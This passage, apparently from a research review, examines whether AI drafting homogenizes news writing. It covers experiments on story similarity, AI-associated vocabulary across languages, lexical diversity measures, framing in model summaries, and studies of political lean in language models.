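The stories in both AI groups were more similar to one another than the stories written without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's average similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. These increases are small, but the scores of all the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Offering more ideas hardly reduced the convergence, perhaps because writers who could get five asked for only two or three on average.

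The third experiment, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), tested suggestions that appear automatically as someone types. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. For about half of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused.

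The model's suggestions made essays within each country more alike and moved Indian writers' essays towards American styles. Before a writer had given any local detail, the model tended to suggest pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival. Some Indians who did write about their own food and festivals described them more as a Western visitor might.

Writers accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but the model's text made up, on average, 53% of the Indian writers' essays and 42% of the American writers'. A journalist who rejects most of a model's suggestions can therefore still publish a story that is half AI-written, and may sincerely remember writing nearly all of it.

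The evidence for convergence within each country is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. The essays by the 24 Indians who wrote without AI, for example, form 1,104 pairs, but each essay appears in 23 of them. A statistical test that treats the pairs as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

Text length can also distort similarity scores (*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, 2026), but length is unlikely to explain much here. All of Doshi and Hauser's stories had to be eight sentences long, and the essays in the Indian and American groups were of similar length. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the essays averaged 368 words with InstructGPT and 381 with GPT-3.

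### Better texts and less variety

A group of texts can become less varied even when each text stays as good or improves. Suppose three reporters write different openings for the hospital story, and readers would rate the daily's 8 out of 10, the broadcaster's 7 and the town paper's 5. If a model then gives all three reporters the same opening, which readers would rate 8, the average rises from 6.7 to 8 and no outlet's opening gets worse, but readers get one opening instead of three.

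A reader who sees only the town paper is better off. The loss of variety affects only people who compare several outlets, or a public that depends on different newsrooms noticing different things. This also explains how Doshi and Hauser could find higher novelty ratings but less variety. Each rater read six stories, too few to notice how often an idea recurred across the whole group.

Writing with a shared AI model has been compared to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Whether newspapers face such a dilemma depends on how many papers people read. If many people read several, a paper loses something by sounding like its rivals and has a reason to use the model differently. But a paper keeps the whole benefit of a better story and loses almost nothing from the sameness if most people read only one.

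Later research mostly fits this pattern, though much of it cites the same few experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research on creativity at work, concludes that AI can make people's work both more equal in quality and more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a brainstorming experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model had given different people similar suggestions.

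*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a history of writing in one research field, reports that controlled studies give only "partial support" to the claim that AI makes writing more homogeneous. It also summarizes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged.

### What carries over to newsrooms

The experiments differ from newsroom work in how people and models divide the task. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model supplied an idea and a person wrote the story. In the two essay experiments, a person wrote and the model suggested the next words. When a reporter pastes in notes and asks for 400 words, the person supplies the material and the model does the writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats homogenization as a result of how the work is divided, and examines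 how diversity changes with the stage at which a person joins an otherwise automated process. For news, the choice of angle may be the stage that matters most. A reporter who decides to write about the night drive and has a model draft the story could produce something more distinctive than a colleague who asks the model for an angle and writes every word.

Journalists also have their own interview notes, which should make their drafts less alike. Even a little context can change what a model writes. In a preliminary test, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched from Western to Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context. In the Korean findings, though, journalists who used a model cited fewer of the first-hand sources that would make their stories different, which weakens this protection.

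Professional skill doesn't fully protect writers from homogenization. The writers in Padmakumar and He's study had relevant experience, and their essays still became more alike. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the most creative writers' ratings barely rose, but they asked for AI ideas as often as everyone else, and a story can become more similar to other people's without getting better or worse.

None of the three experiments included an editor. A good editor might cut a stock phrase or send the reporter back for another interview. But an editor who can't see a rival's draft and thinks the model's opening reads well has little reason to change that opening.

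The writers in the experiments also had no particular reason to differ from each other. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that what people stand to gain affects how they work with a model, and news organizations reward both exclusives and speed. A reporter chasing an exclusive can't get it from a model that gives everyone else the same answer, but one who has ten minutes to match a rival's story may accept an ordinary draft.

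Reporters on deadline might use more sources or fewer when they have a model. Indian participants who had AI suggestions finished their tasks 35% faster than those who didn't, and American participants finished 30% faster. A reporter who saved that much time could use it to report in person or find another source. In Korea, however, the number of visible sources in journalists' articles stayed lower after they adopted a model. If the model did save them time, they don't seem to have used it to find more people to quote.

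## Word choice in published news since ChatGPT

If newspapers print text that a model wrote, words that the model uses more often than human writers do should become more common in the news. This has happened in most of the languages researchers have checked. But outlets can all use a word more often without becoming more alike, and the largest studies don't record which outlet published each article.

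### Finding a model's favourite words

For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 sentences per language from a public collection of sentences from news websites. The sentences dated from 2020–2021, before ChatGPT. Juzek cut each one in half and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a new ending from the first half.

Suppose a sentence began "The hospital's chief executive told staff on Tuesday that the maternity ward would close in the autumn". The journalist might have gone on "because it had failed for two years to find enough midwives for nights", while the model wrote "emphasizing the importance of patient safety". Juzek looked at the first 12 tokens of each ending and counted how many endings contained each word. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, after adding a half to each:

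score = ln((model endings + 0.5) / (human endings + 0.5))

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists', or about 324 times as many, so its score is ln(5,180.5 / 16.5) ≈ 5.75. Adding 0.5 to each count makes it possible to score words that no journalist used. "Additionally" appeared in 421 model endings and no human ones, and ranked first in the English list with a score of 6.74.

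Some entries in the lists are probably errors from the software that reduces words to their dictionary forms. The top Spanish word, *testigos* (witnesses), supposedly appeared in 146 model endings and none of the journalists', although it is an ordinary word in crime reporting.

The lists also describe OpenAI's models better than other companies'. GPT-4.1-mini came out after the period Juzek studied, but its word rankings correlated strongly (0.86 to 0.96) with those of the OpenAI models in use in 2023–2024. The correlation was 0.85 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku and only 0.46 with Google's Gemini. This method could therefore miss many of the words a newspaper picked up from drafting with Gemini.

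### What happened to those words

Juzek took the 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language and compared how often they appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. As a control, Juzek tracked 20 words that the model and the journalists had used about equally.

| Language | Change in the model's 20 favourite words |
|---|---|
| Romanian | +88.9% |
| German | +70.8% |
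| Czech | +49.7% |
| English | +25.5% |
| Korean | −22.2% |
| Japanese | −29.9% |
| Persian | −33.2% |
| Mean of all 34 languages | +15.1% |
| Mean for the control words | −4.5% |

The favourite words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The result depends somewhat on the length of the list. With 50 words per language, the mean rise was 9.9%, while the control words fell by 3.5%.

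These words are still rare. "Emphasize" rose from 17.9 to 25.7 uses per million tokens in English news. For stories of about 500 words, that is one use in every 78 stories, up from one in every 111. "Additionally" rose from 15.2 to 22.6 uses per million, and "importance" from 39.9 to 44.1.

These figures are not a reliable way to estimate how much news is AI-written. In Juzek's test, the model used "emphasize" about 4,300 times per million tokens. At that rate, the whole increase could come from model text making up only 0.2% of English news. Detectors have found much more AI text than that in American newspapers, though that was in 2025. Models probably use the word far less when they draft a whole story from notes, and editors may remove it.

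Juzek could track a few of the words from 2012 onward in ten languages. Their frequency stayed fairly level until 2021, with some slow increases, and rose more steeply after 2022. The timing is consistent with an effect of chatbots, but Juzek stresses that the evidence is only correlational.

The eight falls are harder to explain. Juzek suggests that the collection may have drawn on different websites in different years, but it lacks the source information needed to correct for this. The study may also have ended too early to detect a rise in Korean. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) examined 398,296 abstracts and found no sign of model vocabulary in 2023. It began to appear in late 2024 and rose steeply in 2025. By 2026, a verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with the 5.3% predicted from the earlier trend. Newspapers may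 have adopted AI sooner or later than scholars did, so this is only a possible explanation for the fall in Korean news.

Lee also found that the words typical of AI writing changed between 2025 and 2026 as new models replaced old ones. The words on a fixed list may therefore eventually become rarer, even in a newspaper that uses AI more each year.

### The same meanings in different languages

The model tended to overuse words with similar meanings across unrelated languages. Juzek translated the top 200 words in each of the 34 lists and looked for three meanings. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" appeared in 24 lists, nouns such as "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

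An automated test gave a similar result. For each of the 20 top English words, software found the closest match in meaning among the top 200 words of every other language. The average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for randomly chosen English words. But the software was unreliable for individual words. It scored the similarity of "emphasize" to its direct Dutch translation, *beklemtonen*, at 0.47, and to a Dutch verb meaning "to finish" at 0.65.

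Juzek thinks the model may have learned these preferences mainly from English text, or from people who rated English answers, and then carried them into other languages. A Czech newspaper and a Portuguese one could therefore both start stressing the importance of things. Juzek points out that this doesn't mean the two languages are becoming more alike overall. Similarity between two Czech papers matters more for editorial homogenization, since few readers would compare a Czech paper with a Portuguese one.

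### Variety within an article

A rise in some words could come with either a richer or a poorer vocabulary. The simplest measure of lexical diversity, or variety of vocabulary, is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. "The ward will close and the ward will not reopen" has ten words, seven of them different, so its ratio is 0.7. Long texts score lower because writers inevitably repeat words. Researchers have several ways to correct for this:

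- **MATTR** calculates the ratio for every run of 50 words in the text and averages the results.
- **MTLD** counts how many words it takes for the ratio to fall below 0.72, then starts again from the next word. The score is the average length of these stretches. In the example, the first stretch ends at the second "ward", when five of seven words are different (0.71).
- **Maas** adjusts for length with logarithms. Unlike the other two, it gives a lower score to a more varied text.

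In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) applied all three to random samples of online news from 20 English-speaking countries. They removed common words such as "the", then compared 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024. They also counted words that suddenly became more frequent in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT, such as "delve". To see how much the scores vary by chance, they split each year's sample in half and compared the halves.

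| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Difference | Difference between halves of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas | 0.0147 | 0.0148 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| MTLD | 214.5 | 254.7 | 40.2 | 5.1 |
| Model-style words | 0.230% | 0.347% | 0.117 points | 0.016 points |

The share of model-style words rose by half, or about one extra word in every 850, but vocabulary did not become less varied. Of three measures of lexical diversity, MATTR and Maas barely changed and MTLD rose by 19%. Fitterer and colleagues had expected diversity to fall. They don't treat the MTLD result as a real increase, because that should also have shown up on the other two measures. They suggest that writing assistants may replace repeated words with synonyms.

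The comparison has no years between 2018 and 2024, so it can't show whether the model-style words became more common before or after ChatGPT. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found that the variety of grammar and word types in *New York Times* lead paragraphs hardly changed between the winter of 2023–2024 and the spring of 2025. Both periods came after ChatGPT's release, though, and the *Times* told its staff not to draft articles with AI.

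A more serious problem is that these measures are calculated for one text at a time. If three newspapers each replace the second "ward" in a story with "unit" and the third with "facility", each story's vocabulary becomes more varied while the three stories become more alike.

A model can score high on MTLD, a measure of vocabulary diversity, and still repeat itself across texts. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models on writing emails, social posts, essays and workplace messages. Every model had a higher average MTLD than the human texts in the same category, although differences in length may explain some of this. Yet a model's answers to the same request often began with the same five words. Mistral Large scored 91 on a scale from 0 (no repeated openings) to 100 (always the same opening).

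Something similar has happened in published research. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that MTLD, a measure of vocabulary diversity, rose by 18.9% in papers from one computing conference, while the use of shared four-word phrases rose by about a tenth.

### How AI-written paragraphs differ

Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, compared news text that detectors attribute to AI with other news text. They ran three detectors on over 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as AI-generated if at least two flagged it. They found that AI use had grown at local and college papers. In the flagged opinion pieces, sentences in the first 40% were the most likely to be AI-written, and those in the last fifth were the least likely. Writers may have let a model start the piece and written the conclusion themselves.

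The researchers then compared the style of about 600 paragraphs that one detector, GPTZero, had most confidently labelled as human or AI.

| Average per paragraph | Human | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, adverbs and other modifiers | 38.5 | 47.7 | +24% |
| Function words, such as "of" and "the" | 74.3 | 91.2 | +23% |
| Nouns and punctuation | 96.6 | 119.3 | +24% |
| Names of people, nationalities and groups | 6.6 | 5.3 | −19% |

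Ansari and colleagues conclude that AI text uses more modifiers and function words. But the counts in the first three rows rose by almost the same proportion, which suggests that the AI paragraphs were simply about a quarter longer. The fall in names is more convincing evidence of a difference in word choice, because longer paragraphs should contain more names. The AI paragraphs had about a third fewer names relative to their length.

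Names help distinguish one newspaper's story from another's. Gude and colleagues found that newer models also avoided names, dates and measurements when they wrote lead paragraphs. But those models had only a headline and the first three words, so they had few facts to include.

Ansari and colleagues also argue that AI is making local papers' vocabulary more like that of major ones. On a measure called Brunet's index, human-written paragraphs scored 66.8 at major outlets and 55.1 at local ones. AI paragraphs scored 77.1 and 75.1, a gap of 2.0 points instead of 11.7. They interpret the higher scores as richer vocabulary, but the index normally falls as vocabulary becomes richer, and they don't give their formula. Length may also have affected the result, since AI paragraphs at local papers had 61% more modifiers than human ones.

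Of these comparisons, only this one separates types of outlet, and even its evidence is indirect. It compares the averages of two groups of papers, so individual papers within a group could still differ widely. The paragraphs were also the easiest for a detector to classify, which probably exaggerates the contrast between human and AI writing.

### Why a shared rise doesn't prove convergence

Invented figures for the word "emphasize" show what a market-wide count can miss. Each number is the word's uses per million words.

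| | Daily | Broadcaster | Town paper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2024, if all use it more | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2024, if they converge | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2024, if only the daily changes | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The average rises by 50% in all three versions of 2024, but the differences between outlets stay the same in the first, disappear in the second and grow in the third. Juzek's method would give the same result each time, because the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no outlet names. Fitterer and colleagues' samples have the same weakness, since much of the information about where articles came from was missing.

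Measuring how much articles differ from each other tests for homogenization more directly. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined 379,583 articles published between January 2018 and November 2023 by Patch, a network of American local news sites. The study scored each article on five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, then calculated how widely the scores varied each month. If three stories score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 one month and all score 0.6 the next, the average stays the same but the variation disappears.

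The variation dropped when ChatGPT came out and kept falling over the following year. But months with more AI-written articles were not followed by significantly lower variation, although this pattern did appear in short stories on Reddit and in research abstracts. The test could easily have missed an effect, because it looked for delays of up to 20 months in only 71 months of data. Something else may also have changed at Patch to cause the sudden drop, since few contributors can have been using ChatGPT in its first weeks.

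Even a clear result would not have shown whether news outlets are becoming more alike, because the study measures differences among 19,584 contributors to one company, Patch, and not differences between rival outlets. Two articles can also have equally varied vocabulary and equally complex sentences but use different phrases.

### Other reasons for the rise

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, warn that new topics can make a word more common even if writers don't use AI. The pandemic dominated the news in 2020–2021, and AI became a major story in 2023. Journalists may have written "revolutionize" more often because they were quoting chatbot vendors. Control words don't rule this out, since they may belong to other topics.

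Lee tested this explanation by pairing each Korean abstract from 2026 with the most similar earlier abstract from the same journal. The shift in vocabulary remained about as large. But when Lee counted only words that three language models all classed as stylistic, the estimated minimum share of AI-processed abstracts fell from 33% to about 15%. News researchers could use the same pairing method, for example by matching a newspaper's 2024 story about a hospital closure with its 2021 story about another closure.

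Translation could also spread the words. A newspaper that runs translated English stories may pick up English habits, and it may use a language model to translate the stories. Lee found that typical signs of translation became rarer in the Korean abstracts as the new words became more common, so translation doesn't seem to explain the change there. Newspapers may differ because they translate agency copy every day.

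Journalists may also pick up ChatGPT's favoured words without using a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, looked for these words in unscripted speech, where a speaker can't paste in a chatbot's text. They compared "delve" with a set of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. According to Lee's summary, "delve" rose abruptly in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. A reporter could absorb such words from press releases, interviews or rival papers.

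Word choice within individual articles could help separate these explanations. If writers picked up words one at a time, the new words would often appear beside the old ones. In Korean abstracts from 2026, a common plain verb appeared in 7.3% of those that used a rising word and 12.7% of the others. This suggests that whole texts had changed style, as expected if a model wrote or revised them. But Lee notes that a person who had adopted the whole style could produce the same pattern.

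If words typical of AI text appear in the news because models draft it, an outlet can avoid them by drafting without AI. But if journalists are picking up those words themselves, even an outlet that bans AI may start to sound like the others.

### Data that would show convergence

A proper test of whether outlets' wording has converged would need articles from before and after November 2022, labeled by outlet. Researchers would group them by event and set aside agency copy, as *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* does for Danish news. The archive would have to be large, because removing agency copy cut the Danish collection from 104,761 articles to 51,005. Researchers could then measure how much each pair of outlets differed in wording on the same events, and whether those differences shrank.

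Another approach would be to test whether software can still tell the outlets apart. In a similar test, Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess American politicians' parties from their speeches, then had AI models rewrite the speeches. The score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.49. For newspapers, researchers could train one program on articles from 2021 and another on articles from 2024, after removing place names and reporters' names. If the second program confused the papers more often, their writing would have become harder to distinguish.

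To link such a change to AI, researchers would also need to know which company's model each newsroom adopted and when. They could then check whether word choice converged more among newspapers that adopted the same company's model than among those that chose different ones or none.

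## Framing and political lean in model-written text

Word counts are a poor measure of what newspapers argue. Two newspapers can describe a hospital closure in nearly the same words but blame different people for it, or share few words and still lead readers to the same conclusion. Researchers have therefore looked separately at how models frame events and which political positions their texts take. Almost all of this research tests models outside newsrooms.

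### How often models frame a story

For *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied 15,499 short summaries that 27 language models wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it interpreted the event in a recognizable way, for example by assigning blame, using loaded words or stressing one aspect. One human-written summary reported a study's finding that South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal", which is compatible with the facts but adds a judgment.

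Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. As a check, a specialist in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the models labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for these errors by counting each "framed" label as 0.778 and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If the models label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is (60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100, or about 53%.

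People also framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded that rate. In health and science, people framed only 31% of summaries, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Smaller models often framed less than people did, but many of their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

The correction keeps every model's score between 16.3% and 77.8%, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are. The correction also assumes that the voting models are equally reliable for every system and for human writers, although the experts checked only model-written summaries. The systems in the study are now several generations old.

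A bigger problem for research on homogenization is that the measure records whether a summary has a frame, but not which one. If three papers present the closure of the maternity ward as a money problem, a staffing problem and a danger to mothers, all three stories count as framed, even though the coverage is diverse. Coverage would converge only if models tended to use the same frame, which the study doesn't test.

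Models further trained on the BBC's summaries used framing roughly 8 to 19 percentage points less often than the same models without that training. A model trained on an outlet's own archive may therefore reproduce that outlet's framing habits. The BBC's are fairly restrained, so training on a tabloid's archive might increase framing instead.

### Imposed and inherited frames

If a model puts its own frame on whatever it receives, rival papers' stories will become more alike. If it keeps the frame of the reporter's notes, the differences between papers can survive, unless every reporter pastes in the same press release.

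Models may weaken an article's framing as well as add their own. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) tests instructions that tell a model to find the morally loaded words in an article and keep them in its summary. Human raters thought these summaries preserved the article's moral framing better, without a loss of overall quality. Experts who reviewed them stressed keeping quotations intact and warned that a model could add or alter moral framing. A newspaper with a strong voice might therefore lose less of it by telling the model to keep morally loaded words than by simply asking for a summary.

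Framing is often most concentrated in the headline, according to *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), because the headline has to compress the whole story and many people read it on its own. Some newsrooms that restrict AI drafting still let staff ask a model for headlines, as the *New York Times* did in 2025. Even when a reporter chooses the angle, does the interviews and writes the whole article, an editor could publish it under a headline with a model's framing.

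A model's judgment of a story can also depend on how someone else has framed it. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing only the named source changed models' outputs. The paper grades the framing of 63,926 Chinese headlines on five levels and tests whether different headlines for the same facts change a model's judgment. It also tests whether adding the full article helps, since earlier research had left unclear whether this removes a headline's influence or only dilutes it. This matters most to a newsroom when a reporter pastes in a competitor's article.

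None of these studies tested whether a model keeps the frame in a reporter's notes when it writes a full draft. The best evidence on whether models keep a writer's angle comes from research on political positions, where researchers can compare the position someone asked for with the one the model wrote.

### Political questionnaires

Early research on political lean gave models multiple-choice surveys designed for people. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of American survey respondents. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, models further trained on human feedback tended to answer like more liberal, better educated and richer Americans. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that Rozado gave 24 models eleven political orientation tests in 2024, and that most of the models' responses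 were left of centre.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American voters using 46 questions from a large voter survey, combining the answers into a single scale. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, and every model scored below zero. But the models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges than with voters. The scale captured only 32% of the variation in the answers.

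Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) argue in *IssueBench* that multiple-choice political tests bear little resemblance to how people use models. A reporter, for example, is unlikely to ask a model whether it strongly agrees that taxes are too high. They cite earlier research by Röttger and others in which models often took different positions when they could answer freely. A questionnaire can therefore show that a model has some political tendency without showing whether that tendency will appear in a draft.

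### Realistic writing requests

Röttger and colleagues built the IssueBench test from real requests to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue, from 1.77 million opening messages. They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). Combining the issues, wordings and templates gave 2.49 million requests.

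In late 2024, the researchers tested eight models from four families, using 1,000 of the templates. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also rated all the responses on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with neutral in the middle. With neutral wording, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues.

Text written by GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on 69 issues, including the ethics of abortion, and mostly for or against on 111 others. Some of these stances were uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. But the text also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which divide American voters.

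The positive and negative wordings show how far a model keeps a writer's position. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues and consistently unfavourable ones on 197. But on 77 issues with positive wording and 86 with negative wording, it usually added an unrequested mention of the other side.

The more often the model wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly unfavourable one on request (a correlation of −0.65). A writer who disagrees with the model's default stance can therefore usually get a text that argues their side, but it may be weaker than what a writer on the other side would get.

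#### How similar the models were

Röttger and colleagues also compared how often each pair of models took each stance. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if two models' distributions of stances are identical and 1 if they have no stance in common. No pair averaged more than 0.02, a degree of similarity the researchers call striking.

However, the measure makes moderate differences look small. Suppose one model supports a policy in 58% of its texts and opposes it in 42%, while another does the reverse. Their divergence is only about 0.02 on the standard formula, but two newspapers that differed by that much would probably have noticeably different opinion pages.

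The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote positively about China's political system, while the others were more negative. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek, another Chinese model, which consistently supported the Chinese government where most other models opposed it.

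Röttger and colleagues related the stances to political parties using votes on 20 of the issues by visitors to iSideWith, an American website. They scored models and voters from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). All the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones on 17 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), but the models were clearly opposed (−0.51 to −0.47). The site's visitors are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

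The researchers couldn't determine where the lean came from. Training text is one possible source. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ceron and colleagues in which left-leaning documents made up most of the political text used to train models. Post-training could also produce the lean, even if the developer had no partisan intention. For example, a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness.

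### Ratings by readers

Researchers can also ask readers to judge slant. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the slant of two answers at a time, collecting 180,126 judgments. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

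The slant was more visible on some topics than on others. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Because the parties agree, the result is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. But readers can perceive a slant in an accurate answer and miss a slant that comes from omission. In Entman's example of the Gulf War debate, Americans who heard only about war and sanctions could have rated the coverage as balanced.

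Schaul (2026) repeated a version of this test for the *Washington Post* in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, counting the arguments in each answer instead of asking readers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

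A Swedish study reached a different conclusion about the same companies' models. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), researchers had six models perform 77 writing tasks, including opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign. The roughly 148,000 texts favoured no single party and were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was mostly neutral, while Grok differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

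The two results for OpenAI's models may both be right. Schaul counted the arguments in answers to questions, while the Swedish team classified the overall position of longer texts. A text can use mostly one side's arguments without taking an overall position. Sweden's political center may also be to the left of America's, so a newspaper can't assume that a finding about a model's lean in one country will hold in another.

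### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of their models' political neutrality, and both have an interest in good results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

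- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying the user's political views
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side without being asked to
- refusing political questions without a good reason

Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, especially liberal ones. A reporter's interview notes are seldom as charged as those questions, but a campaign group's press release can be.

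OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about political drafts. OpenAI also defined objectivity, wrote the reference answers and supplied the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from opposite political sides. Another Claude model judged whether both requests received equally good help. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3% of cases, up from 94.9% for its predecessor.

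Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats opposing requests equally, not which side its writing takes when the request doesn't specify one. A model could write equally good speeches for and against the death penalty and still argue against it whenever someone asks for "an article about the death penalty", a lean that IssueBench would detect.

An outside test gives much lower scores. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also uses politically opposed pairs, and separately scores the models' consistency in sentiment and in helpfulness. The table shows some of the results.

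| Model | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's 98.3%, because the tests cover different models and define consistency differently. But every model in the table did worse on sentiment than on helpfulness. A model may agree to write an article for each side and still write one more warmly.

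Newer models were not steadily more consistent. OpenAI's average fell by more than 20 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, then partly recovered. Grok also changed in whose views it accommodated. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberal users' views but still accommodated those of conservative users. The two releases' average scores differed little when refusals were counted as neutral (5.10 and 4.72, where 5 is neutral). Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change in accommodation.

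### The American neutrality order

Political pressure has given companies a reason to publicize such tests. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

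In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. He gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules so that new contracts would include the principles. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased output. They may also ask for the default instructions and the results of bias tests. In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued a letter under the same title to carry out the guidance in its own purchasing.

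The guidance sets no test for models and no limit on political lean. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares the guidance to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. It doesn't apply to newspapers, and would affect them only if a company changed the model it sells to everyone.

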